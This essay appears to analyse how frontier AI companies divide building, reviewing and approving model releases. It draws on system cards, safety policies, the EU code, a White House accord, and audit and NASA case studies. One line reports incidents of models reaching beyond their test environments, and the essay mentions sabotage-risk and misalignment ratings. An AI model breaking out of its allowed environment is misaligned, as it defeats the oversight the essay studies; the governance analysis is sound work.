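# Separating the people who build AI models from the people who approve them

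## Who builds, who checks and who approves a frontier AI model

Organisations that make complicated and dangerous things often have one group design and test a system and someone else approve it as safe. Banks ask staff who did not build a lending or trading model to check it. Aviation authorities certify aircraft that manufacturers design. Since 2023, several companies that train frontier models, the most capable AI systems, have written a similar division into their safety policies. This guards against people's tendency to judge their own work leniently, especially when a launch date is near. However, the person who approves a system usually knows less about it than the people asking for approval.

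Industries use different names for these parties, but a few plain terms cover them all. The builder is the person or team that trains, tests and documents the system. A reviewer examines the builder's evidence and reports on it, and may or may not have the power to stop a release. The approver is the person or body whose decision allows the release. The sign-off is the recorded act by which the approver accepts responsibility for going ahead. One person can hold more than one of these roles.

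### From training to signature

On 9 June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released a new language model in two forms. It released Claude Fable 5 to the general public and Claude Mythos 5 only to vetted partners who defend important software. Both have the same weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two, a public document of more than 300 pages, describes much of the process from training to release.

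Anthropic's own researchers and engineers built the model. They trained it on web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, then trained it further towards the character described in a company document called Claude's constitution. Anthropic also engages crowd workers through outside platforms to help improve its models by choosing between answers and trying to provoke bad ones.

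Testing ran alongside training, because Anthropic saves snapshots of a model as it develops and tests several of them. These tests, called evaluations, are structured attempts to find out what a model can do or tends to do. Anthropic ran most of them in-house. Some were more like field trials than exams. In one, six teams had 16 hours to design a defence of rice against a hypothetical engineered fungus. Each team paired a biologist with an expert in using language models. The biologists were plant disease specialists on three teams and general microbiologists on the other three. Independent experts graded the plans, and two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility.

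A result like that depends on elicitation, the work of prompting, equipping or fine-tuning a model so that a test shows its full ability. A model that refuses to discuss pathogens will do badly on a pathogen test whatever its ability. Anthropic therefore used a "helpful-only" version, without the usual safeguards against harmful answers, for its red-teaming (attempts by experts to draw out dangerous help) and several other biology tests. In the chemistry trials, the model also gave more help to people who knew more and who worked harder to elicit it. Anthropic (2026) admits on its policy page that a review of its first year under its safety policy found some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing before answering or taking the best of several attempts.

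Even at this stage, the people who run the tests know more than those who have to rely on them. The helpful-only version was an earlier snapshot than the model Anthropic released. In a footnote to the card, Anthropic says it did not directly compare the two but expects their risk-relevant capabilities to be broadly similar. That may well be right, and the engineers who handled both versions presumably have grounds for expecting it, but readers have only the footnote to go on. Economists call this an information asymmetry, meaning that one party to a decision knows relevant things that the other does not.

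Some testers came from outside Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit that measures how much AI models can do on their own, looked at whether the model could automate AI research. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested its hacking ability and tried to break its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte ran a panel of specialists in biological defence. Anthropic says outside testers' work contributes to its risk findings and launch decisions, but this role as reviewers does not give them authority to approve the model.

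Anthropic's subject experts then wrote up their results, asked colleagues for comments and sent the file to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for the company's policy on catastrophic risk. This officer makes what Anthropic calls the "ultimate determination" of how a new model changes the latest Risk Report, a periodic document in which the company argues how large the severe risks from all its models are. Older industries use a similar document called a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

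In June, Anthropic had to decide whether Mythos 5 had reached its threshold for models that could stand in for the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new biological or chemical weapon. The rice exercise gave the strongest single sign that it might have, but the model was weak at open-ended ideas and at recovering from serious mistakes. Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of the threshold, called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models", and released Fable 5 with filters that pass frontier biology requests to an older model. It had been more restrictive with the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, judging the jump in capability too large for general release and giving the model to a limited set of partners for defensive security work.

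A busy approver reads the summary first, and it may not match the full text. For the first two weeks after the launch, the card's executive summary listed the risk from misaligned behaviour (the model acting on aims its makers did not intend) as "low", while the chapter it summarised listed it as "very low". Anthropic corrected the summary on 25 June. The error overstated the risk and probably changed nothing, but anyone who read only the summary got the wrong rating.

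### Approval at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Besides the officer's determination about risk, someone must decide whether to launch the model. In November 2025, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, compared the published safety policies of eight companies, Anthropic's policy gave the go/no-go decision jointly to its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer. Before the company moved ahead, the decision went to the board of directors and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect some of its directors.

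Anthropic has since rewritten that policy, which changes what an approver has to judge. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the earlier version set out levels of capability and the protections each level would require. An approver could at least ask whether the model had reached a level and whether the protections were in place. Since version 3.0, released in February 2026, the policy has relied much more on the Risk Report, which is an argument about the overall size of a risk. Weighing that argument takes more knowledge of the subject than checking a list of levels and protections. The lists had already been getting harder to apply. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic said that ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for automated AI research now required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

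Since April 2026, the Trust can ask for an outside review of a Risk Report and approves Anthropic's choice of outside reviewers, and Anthropic must brief it regularly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has separate provisions for the choice of reviewers, their timing and access, and the content of their reviews. METR has already served as an outside reviewer. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the evidence it saw included five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of the report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic also has internal reviewers. When it removed text from a public report on sabotage risk from an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, it kept the full version open to its Stress-Testing Team and to its technical staff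 more broadly.

OpenAI separates advising from deciding more sharply. Its Safety Advisory Group, drawn from several parts of the company, reads reports on what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, then advises whether those safeguards are enough. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee can reverse leadership's decision or order a different course. The Future of Life Institute describes how this process worked for GPT-5, released in 2025. The advisory group reviewed a Capabilities Report and concluded that the model's reasoning version had reached the "High" threshold, which required OpenAI to have sufficient safeguards before deployment. The company's Preparedness Team then compiled a second report on those safeguards, after outside testers had tried to defeat them.

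OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, an undated document that explains how the company complies with Californian and European law, gives the advisory group the same role. OpenAI commits to writing a justification, informed by the group's recommendations, for accepting any remaining risk. The justification must also cover the foreseeable conditions under which it might stop holding. This requirement is useful because it makes the builder record, at the time of the decision, what would change its mind. As a second overseer, the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the legal provider of the company's models in the European Union, oversees systemic risk for EU purposes.

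A single approver is harder to identify at Google DeepMind. The Future of Life Institute's entry draws on version 2.0 of the company's Frontier Safety Framework, although version 3.0 had come out two months before the comparison. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google DeepMind prepares a response plan, which "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review and approve. The examples given are the Google DeepMind AGI (artificial general intelligence) Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council "and/or" the Google Trust & Compliance Council. These councils approve a plan for dealing with a dangerous capability, which may or may not amount to approving the model's release.

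Other companies had written down less. Meta left the decision to a leadership team without saying who was on it, and xAI identified no oversight body. The institute found no published safety framework from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba.

Even the three better-documented companies differ widely. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, its Responsible Scaling Officer both judged the evidence and shared in the launch decision. At OpenAI, the group that studies the evidence most closely can only advise. Of the three companies' entries in the comparison, only OpenAI's lists a body outside management with the stated power to reverse a launch decision. But all of these people sit inside the company that wants to release the model, or on a board or trust attached to it.

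### Three lines, and the European code

Auditors have a standard way of arranging this kind of oversight, known as the three lines. The first line is the operating staff, who take risks in the course of their work and are responsible for them. The second, typically a risk or compliance department, sets limits and monitors whether the first keeps to them. The third, internal audit, checks the other two and reports to the board, so that the managers whose work it examines can't suppress its findings. At an AI company, the first line would be the teams that train and ship the model, and the second would be a safety or risk function with its own management. The scheme doesn't specify who approves a launch, so a company could run all three lines properly and still leave that decision to the head of the product team.

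The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI follows much the same pattern. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter deals with systemic risk, meaning severe and large-scale harm from the most advanced models. OpenAI, for example, counts as systemic the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

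Under the code, as the Future of Life Institute paraphrases it, each signatory is to assign responsibility for systemic risk at every level of the organisation. This responsibility has four categories: ownership, support and monitoring, assurance, and oversight. At least one member of the management body handles support and monitoring. Someone like a head of internal audit handles assurance, telling the board whether the company's risk processes are adequate and calling on outside auditors where appropriate. A board committee or one or more independent bodies handle oversight. Signatories must base each go/no-go decision on whether the systemic risks are acceptable, but the paraphrase does not specify which of these people makes the decision.

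Two further provisions of the code bear on the knowledge gap. Under the first, everyone with an assigned responsibility should have suitable staff, money, computing power and access to information. This at least points towards overseers who can run tests on the company's own computers, which would put them in a very different position from those who read a summary. Under the second, signatories must keep internal records of their tests, their main risk decisions and their reasons for at least ten years, and show them on request to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for these models. The records let a regulator reconstruct a decision afterwards, but they are less help to the person deciding whether to approve a model.

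Assurance looked like the weakest part of company practice when the institute made its comparison. The audit provisions it found at Anthropic and OpenAI dealt mostly with security, such as protecting model weights from theft. Google DeepMind mentioned auditing as one example of a possible safeguard, while Meta and xAI did not mention it.

### The White House accord

In the United States, no government official approves a frontier model before its release, though the federal government can examine one early if the company agrees. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, had agreements allowing it to evaluate models before their public release. An executive order in June set up a voluntary review period in which national security agencies can examine the models most capable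 of hacking. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch.

Officials have other tools, and the US government seems to have used one on Fable 5. According to the status note on Bike4Mind's archive entry, *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 — System Card*, access to both models stopped on 12 June, three days after launch, following an export-control directive from the government. The interruption had ended by 24 July, when Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Claude Opus 5, described Fable 5 as the company's most capable general-access model.

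On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and the heads of six companies signed a two-page accord on what the administration now calls "super intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the company signatories: Elon Musk for xAI, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic and, for OpenAI, its president, Greg Brockman. They committed their companies to four layers of "controls and audits":

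1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical threats, and that keep models from breaking into computer systems.
2. An internal team that makes sure those controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of the above and makes sure that repairs happen.

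The clause about breaking into systems came soon after Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments.

The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." But the accord's text, quoted in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

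The four layers resemble the three lines, with a board committee on top and an outside auditor in place of internal audit. They also share that scheme's gap, since the reported terms do not give the board committee or anyone else the decision on a launch. The auditor checks whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, not whether a particular model should be released. A company could therefore pass the audit and still release a model that its own testers thought unsafe, provided the controls had worked as designed. The board committee could perhaps step in, since it must see that the company fixes the problems it finds.

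The September text set no deadlines. On 3 December the companies agreed to some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The news site Semafor, which broke the story, described the agreement as "nonbinding" (quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). The White House published the commitments that evening. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The December list names SpaceX, xAI's parent company,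 in place of xAI.

Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing any of their work. Oddly, companies must hire their auditors a month before they need to have minimum standards for the controls that the auditors will assess. Early auditors might help to shape those standards, or they might have very little to measure a company against.

### The question and three answers

Policies, codes and accords like these add reviewers and overseers around a release, but they contain much less about what an approver has to know. Requiring approval from another person further from the work may not make a decision safer. Separating approval from building may inherently weaken safety decisions, because knowledge is lost with every step from the work. Or it may do harm only when the approver lacks competence, access to the evidence or the power to refuse.

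One option is to have independent people approve the model, on the view that builders have too much at stake to judge their own system and that an independent judge is better even if less informed. Another is to leave approval with the people who know the system, on the view that a signature from someone who cannot follow the evidence adds only delay and false comfort. The third is to keep approval independent but give the approvers technical knowledge of their own. This could come from expert staff or from embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with nearly the same access as employees. It could also come through what bank supervisors call effective challenge, which is critical review by people with the competence, independence and standing to force changes.

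## The case for taking approval away from the builders

People who want someone other than the builder to approve a system usually accept that the builder knows it best, but they doubt that the builder will use this knowledge impartially. A team that has spent a year on a model stands to gain from its release, tends to notice the evidence that it works, and would find it painful to conclude that the year was wasted. Stephen Turcotte, a member of the board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, stated the principle in a remark quoted by the journalist Graham Warwick: "The programme should not be deciding its own margins."

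### Incentive, confirmation bias and escalation

A stake in release, selective attention and sunk effort are separate problems, and a company can fix one while leaving the others in place.

Incentive is the easiest problem to see, because the builder's pay, promotion or market position depends on the system going ahead. At AI companies this pressure can start well before a public launch. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, argue that a company able to automate its own researchers could pull steadily further ahead of its rivals, which gives it a reason to use its best models internally. An approver who acts only at public release would miss that decision. Stix and colleagues propose a dedicated team and a dedicated board to oversee internal use. In general, the remedy for a bad incentive is to change who hires, pays and can dismiss the person making the judgement.

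Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes and to give it more weight. It doesn't require a stake in the outcome. An engineer on a fixed salary who thinks a design is safe will tend to choose tests it passes and explain away odd results. Paying that engineer differently won't help much, but it may help to give someone else the job of looking for evidence against the design, and to treat the system as unsafe until the builder has shown otherwise.

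Escalation of commitment is the tendency to persist with a failing course of action because of the effort, money or reputation already invested in it. Stopping would mean admitting that earlier decisions were mistakes. The natural remedy is a decision-maker who had no part in those decisions, but an approver loses this independence over time. Someone who has approved three versions of a model has a record to defend when reviewing the fourth, even if they have never worked for the builder.

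The best experimental evidence on any of this concerns incentives, and it comes from factory chimneys and drains in western India.

### The Gujarat auditors

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat set up environmental audits for plants likely to pollute heavily. Each plant in the group discussed here hired and paid a private audit firm. The firm visited in three seasons of the year, measured pollutants in the wastewater and boiler exhaust, and sent a report to the state regulator. The safeguards were good on paper. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, its teams had to meet technical standards and renew their certification every two years, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

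Hardly anyone involved trusted the results. A plant could reportedly buy an audit report for 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (roughly $200 to $300), while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year randomized trial of a different arrangement. It covered all 473 plants they found eligible for these audits in two industrial regions. The 240 control plants went on choosing and paying their own auditors. For the 233 treated plants, four things changed:

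1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the average cost of the work and leave a small margin.
3. Technical staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of these back-checks but not where they would fall.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors earned 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the more accurate half 52,500.

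Late in the second year, the colleges also made unannounced back-checks at a sample of control plants, which let the researchers compare reported pollution with actual pollution under both systems. In the control group, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for suspended particulate matter, a common air pollutant, and placed 73% in a narrow band just below it. The back-checks found only 19% in that band and 59% over the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the control auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

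The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though 39% of treated auditors' particulate readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks. About six months after the last audits, emissions at treated plants were also lower than at control plants, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because of cleaner wastewater. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all of the reductions. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator enforced the limit. It rarely threatened closure or cut off electricity when plants were slightly over the limit, but did so more than 70% of the time when a reading exceeded ten times the limit. Honest reporting therefore seems to have changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was prepared to act on it.

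Some audit firms worked under both systems at once (15 of the 34 firms in the second year), and they provide the most useful evidence for the argument about independence. When the researchers compared each firm's readings under the two systems, those from treated plants were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance. A comparison that also adjusted for actual pollution found a difference in the same direction but was too imprecise to rule out chance. These firms already had the skills to measure pollution. Earlier work by the psychologist Max Bazerman and others had suggested that auditors deeply involved with a client can't be impartial even if they try, but in Gujarat, at least, changing auditors' incentives did much to make them impartial.

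The trial doesn't isolate the effect of independence. The researchers introduced the changes as a package because they had too few plants to test each separately, and they doubted that some would work alone. With central payment but no random assignment, for example, plants could still have shopped for a lenient auditor. They also found signs that checking and rewarding accuracy had effects of their own. Reported pollution at treated plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations just as the accuracy bonus began, and auditors became more accurate at control plants after a recent back-check. Neither comparison was randomized.

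A more basic limit is that the trial compared two ways of paying outside auditors and included no plants that approved themselves. It also tested reviewers rather than approvers, since the regulator still decided whether to punish a plant. Its clearest lesson is that nominal separation can be nearly worthless when the party under review chooses and pays the reviewer. Under the White House accord, each company is likewise to hire its own external auditor.

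Pollution is also much easier to check than an AI model's behaviour, because a college technician can return to the same boiler with the same equipment. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments of more than a year may work better where an auditor needs a long time to learn a client's affairs. This probably applies to AI companies, though a longer relationship gives escalation more time to develop.

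### The Columbia board's technical authority

In February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. Insulating foam from the external fuel tank had struck the left wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) blamed NASA's organisation as much as the foam.

The shuttle programme had authority over its own schedule, costs, safety and technical requirements. It also controlled waivers, which are permissions to fly without meeting a requirement. Of 4,222 components whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew, 3,233 had waivers, and more than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. NASA had created a headquarters safety office after the Challenger accident in 1986, but safety staff elsewhere still depended on money from the programmes they were supposed to oversee,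 which "bought" safety services from NASA's centres. One official at the Johnson Space Center represented both the shuttle programme and its overseers, so he had to independently assess his own activities.

Money was only part of the problem. NASA's procedures also seem to have had confirmation bias built into them, which changing anyone's salary would not have removed. The board quoted a 1988 review that found NASA's written reasons for keeping hazardous components "biased toward proving that the design is 'safe'". During Columbia's last flight, managers turned down engineers' request for images of the wing, so the engineers had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the pictures that could have shown it. In the board's view, an organisation with a healthy fear of failure would have demanded proof that the shuttle was safe.

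The history of the foam fits escalation of commitment fairly well, though the board did not use the term. Over 22 years, managers had come to treat foam strikes as a maintenance problem. Two flights before Columbia's last, a piece of foam hit one of the boosters. At the review for the following flight, managers justified going ahead by restating earlier assessments. When the chair of the mission management team looked up that reasoning during Columbia's last flight, she called it "lousy". Perhaps managers found it hard to call a risk unacceptable after accepting it so often, although overconfidence after many safe landings would explain their behaviour about as well.

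The board recommended that NASA set up an independent technical authority. It would set the shuttle's technical standards, decide what counted as an anomaly, analyse hazards across the whole system and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. It alone could grant waivers, so the shuttle programme would still run the shuttle but could no longer waive its own safety requirements. NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

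The board supported this design by pointing to organisations that already worked in a similar way. The US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, which separates technical authority from programme management, had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The Aerospace Corporation, a federally funded research centre, independently verifies launches for the US Air Force. The launches it had checked failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. Neither comparison is close to an experiment, because the organisations differed in many ways besides who approved what. The Aerospace Corporation also had about 2,200 technical staff and its own laboratories, so its record may be due as much to competence as to independence.

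NASA appointed Admiral Walter Cantrell as its Independent Technical Authority in August 2004, and the authority soon passed to its chief engineer, Rex Geveden. Government Executive's *Risky Business* (2005) describes how he used it in the months before the shuttle's return to flight. Earlier chief engineers had mostly advised, but no shuttle could now fly without Geveden's signature, and only he or the experts he authorised could waive a technical requirement. He had delegated his authority to 44 specialists in particular spacecraft systems and engineering disciplines, and NASA paid them from accounts separate from the projects they worked on. About 300 waiver requests were waiting for review, compared with some 6,000 associated with Columbia. Some people at NASA complained privately about how long the reviews were taking, while the chairman of the mission management team praised the "serious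 independent engineering evaluation" he was getting. The account shows that the authority had real power, but it was written before the launch, so it can't show whether flights became safer.

By early 2006, under a new administrator, NASA was moving the authority from individually chosen experts into its existing engineering departments, which included people doing technical work for the projects. NASA seems to have given up some of the approvers' independence so that they would know the work better. Programme managers still could not set their own safety requirements, and the engineers kept a separate chain of command up to the administrator. Before a flight, the engineers certified that the requirements were adequate, the programme manager certified that the programme had met them, and safety staff certified that the manager had complied. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* describe a later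 version with separate authorities for engineering, safety and health, and present it as carrying out the board's recommendation.

A separate line of authority does not guarantee caution. In 2024 Boeing's Starliner capsule had propulsion trouble on a crewed test flight, and NASA brought it back from the International Space Station without its two astronauts. Michigan Public (2026) reports that an investigation found "overly risk-tolerant" leadership, with organisational problems at both Boeing and NASA.

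### Internal audit at AI companies

The closest proposal for AI companies gives its independent staff less power than Geveden had. It concerns internal audit, the third of the three lines, whose staff report to the board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might work, partly to help companies meet the assurance duties in the European code of practice. A chief audit executive would propose an audit plan based on the company's main risks, and the board would approve it.

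The audits would cover risks in the model, the systems around it, and the company's governance. Auditors would ask whether tests for dangerous capabilities reflect what the model can really do, and whether its filters hold up under attack. They would check who can use unreleased models, how well the company protects the weights, and whether its monitoring would catch misuse. They would also examine whether the right people made a release decision with the right information, and whether the company followed its own safety policy.

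Gomez and colleagues expect model audits to give the most direct evidence of danger, but these audits need scarce specialists and go out of date quickly. Governance audits are cheaper and stay valid for longer, but a company can pass one even if its technical controls don't work. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company that had risk registers and incident-handling procedures in writing. It left known software vulnerabilities unpatched, and attackers exploited them in 2017.

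The same tension between independence and technical knowledge affects the choice of auditors. A company's own staff understand its systems and can see secret material without it leaving the company. But outsiders may dismiss their work as "marking one's own homework", and the employees best able to audit a control may have helped design it. Gomez and colleagues suggest cooling-off periods so that nobody audits work they recently left. An outside firm looks more independent and brings established methods, but it knows less about the company's technology, and showing it everything would create a security risk. It may also want to sell the company other services.

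One proposal is to combine internal and external auditing, with an internal chief auditor who brings in outside specialists and controls how much each of them can see. This seems sensible, but the proposal includes no results from an AI company that has tried it. It would also remove only part of the incentive problem. Reporting to the board protects auditors from the product team, but the board of a company racing its competitors has its own reasons to want a release.

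Audits are also slow compared with the pace of releases. Gomez and colleagues say even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks, and they cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so a review could take about half the time between releases. Internal auditors are therefore probably better placed to check how a company makes its release decisions than to approve each model.

### Ignorance and interest

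The main objection to all these arrangements is that independent people may not understand what they are approving. The Columbia board described safety staff who could either rubber-stamp the programme's analyses or argue in a meeting where the other side "almost always has more information and analytic capability". An approver in that position may defer to the builder, so that the approval adds no independent judgement. A more anxious approver may refuse whatever is unfamiliar, which delays safe systems along with dangerous ones.

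Supporters of independence reply that an approver's lack of knowledge is easier to fix than a builder's stake in the outcome. An organisation can hire engineers for the approver, open its records to them and pay for a laboratory, as the Aerospace Corporation shows. More training doesn't reduce a builder's stake, and might even make the builder better at defending a bad decision.

The Gujarat trial supports this reply but also complicates it. The control auditors show that skill is of little use without a reason to be honest. But the researchers largely fixed the auditors' bad incentives within two years by changing who chose and paid them, which suggests that self-interest is not always so hard to correct. They could do this because the auditors' main stake was the fee. A company can't do the same for its builders, whose job is to produce something it can release. The argument is therefore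 stronger when it is limited to builders, because better pay rules can make an outsider fairly impartial but can't do as much for someone whose own work is under review.

Approvers' ignorance may also be harder to fix than the reply implies. In the 1990s NASA handed much of the shuttle's operation to a contractor and moved from "oversight" (detailed inspection) to "insight" (reviews and performance measures). The Columbia board found that this had eroded NASA's own engineering ability. More than two decades later, after the Starliner investigation, NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said the agency was rebuilding its in-house expertise and moving back towards oversight. Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* reports that this includes turning contractor jobs back into civil service ones. An approver's knowledge evidently needs steady funding, and NASA had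 let its own knowledge lapse more than once.

At AI companies the knowledge goes out of date faster, and many of the people who have it work for the builders. An approver who recruits them gains their understanding, but they may still own shares in the company, have friends there and hope to go back. Cooling-off periods and rules against holding shares would reduce this problem, but would also leave fewer people to hire.

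## The case for leaving approval with the people who know the system

In 1970 the British government asked a committee under Lord Robens, then chairman of the National Coal Board, to review workplace safety in Britain. About 1,000 people a year were dying at work, and around half a million were injured. In *Safety and Health at Work* (1972), usually known as the Robens Report, the committee concluded that Britain already had too much safety law, and that the primary responsibility for reducing accidents lay with "those who create the risks and those who work with them".

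People who would leave approval with the builders often worry that if an outsider has to sign off, the builders will start to treat safety as the outsider's job.

### Robens and the people who create the risk

The committee had practical reasons for its view. Nine groups of statutes and nearly 500 sets of regulations covered British workplaces, and seven inspectorates helped enforce them in England alone. When factory inspectors watched 140 building sites for six months in 1966, they counted 270 reportable accidents, of which only 50 involved a clear breach of the rules. They didn't think extra rules would have helped, because most accidents came from working habits, untidiness and human error.

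The Robens committee also thought that so much outside regulation had led managers and workers to see safety as something other people impose. It saw a similar danger in laws that make firms appoint a safety officer, since colleagues sometimes then act as if they were less responsible for safety themselves. The committee preferred a line of responsibility running through ordinary management, from the shop-floor supervisor to one accountable director.

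Dividing responsibility among outsiders can also delay useful advice. Before an explosion at Dudgeons Wharf, where workers were demolishing empty oil tanks, the fire brigade decided that the site was probably the factory inspectors' responsibility. The factory inspector who visited wasn't sure which set of rules applied and asked his superior. The question was still unresolved two weeks later, when the explosion happened. The committee complained that officials had to work out whose job it was before anyone asked which experts were best equipped to help, though it did not blame the explosion on this confusion.

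The committee still supported outside control. It proposed a single national authority with a unified inspectorate, and prosecution for flagrant or reckless offences. The Health and Safety at Work Act followed in 1974. Fifty years later, History of Occupational Safety and Health's *Reflections on Robens* noted that some people regard the resulting changes as transformational, while others call the philosophy behind them naive.

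The principle applies only partly to AI. The committee was writing about hundreds of thousands of workplaces, far too many to inspect often, but only a few companies release frontier models. Workers on a building site also share the danger they create, whereas most of the people a dangerous model could harm have no part in building it. The report's own examples include a disaster that harmed outsiders. In 1966 a coal tip slid onto a school and houses in the Welsh village of Aberfan and killed 144 people. The National Coal Board, which Robens chaired, owned the tip, and new law on the control of tips came only afterwards.

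### Knowledge that is costly to move

Jensen and Meckling (1992) made a broader argument from economics in *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure*. They call knowledge general if it is easy to pass on and specific if it is hard. Prices and quantities are general, while a machine operator's feel for the quirks of one machine is specific. Knowledge counts as passed on only if the recipient understands it well enough to act on it, so selling a student a physics textbook does not transfer physics. An organisation can either pass the knowledge to the person who decides or give the right to decide to the person who has the knowledge. The case for giving that person the right to decide gets stronger as the knowledge gets more specific.

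Suppose a model scores 30% on a test of whether it can plan a laboratory procedure. An approver can easily understand that score, but the researcher who ran the test suspects the model could do much better. She has worked with it for months, knows it tends to give up when a tool returns an error, and noticed it did so unusually often this time. She can write "elicitation may have been weak" in her report. But that sentence would fit almost any report, and the approver couldn't tell from it whether the model's real ability is closer to 35% or 80%. To judge that, the approver would need something like her months of experience with the model.

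Mentioning the tool errors to the approver is harder than it seems, for a reason Jensen and Meckling explain. After a failure, the crucial fact often turns out to be one that somebody could easily have passed on, but nobody knew beforehand that it would be crucial. To be sure of including it, the researcher would have had to pass on all her other observations too, most of which the approver would never use.

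On Jensen and Meckling's assumptions, the best person to make a decision sits somewhere above the best-informed person in the organisation. As a chief executive passes a decision down, the losses from poor information fall, but the losses from conflicting aims rise because the people further down have aims of their own. The decision should stop where one more step down would add as much loss from conflicting aims as it removed from poor information. For an AI release, where the builder has a large stake, that point might be well above the best-informed person.

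Jensen and Meckling also note that large organisations seldom give anyone full control over a major decision. Some people propose and carry out a plan, while others ratify it and monitor the results. Approving a model is a form of ratifying. Jensen and Meckling think an organisation should also move some of these checking powers down the hierarchy when people there have the knowledge needed to use them. Their argument therefore supports putting approvers close to the work, but it doesn't go as far as letting builders approve their own models.

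### The night before Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its solid rocket boosters, letting hot gas escape. Morton Thiokol, a contractor, built the boosters, and project managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center oversaw its work. Above them were the shuttle programme manager, Arnold Aldrich, and NASA's associate administrator for space flight, Jesse Moore. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), often called the Rogers Commission, reconstructed how the decision to launch passed between these people.

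On the afternoon of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the forecast for the next morning's launch was about 26°F (−3°C), far colder than for any previous launch. Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site, asked them to prepare a recommendation and said that engineers, not programme managers, should make the decision.

They presented their case to NASA by telephone at 8.45 that evening. The coldest launch so far had been a year earlier, with the O-rings at about 53°F (12°C). On that flight, hot gas had blown past the first seal and turned the grease behind it jet black. Cold rubber is stiffer and fills a gap more slowly. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, compared it to shoving a brick instead of a sponge into a crack. Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F.

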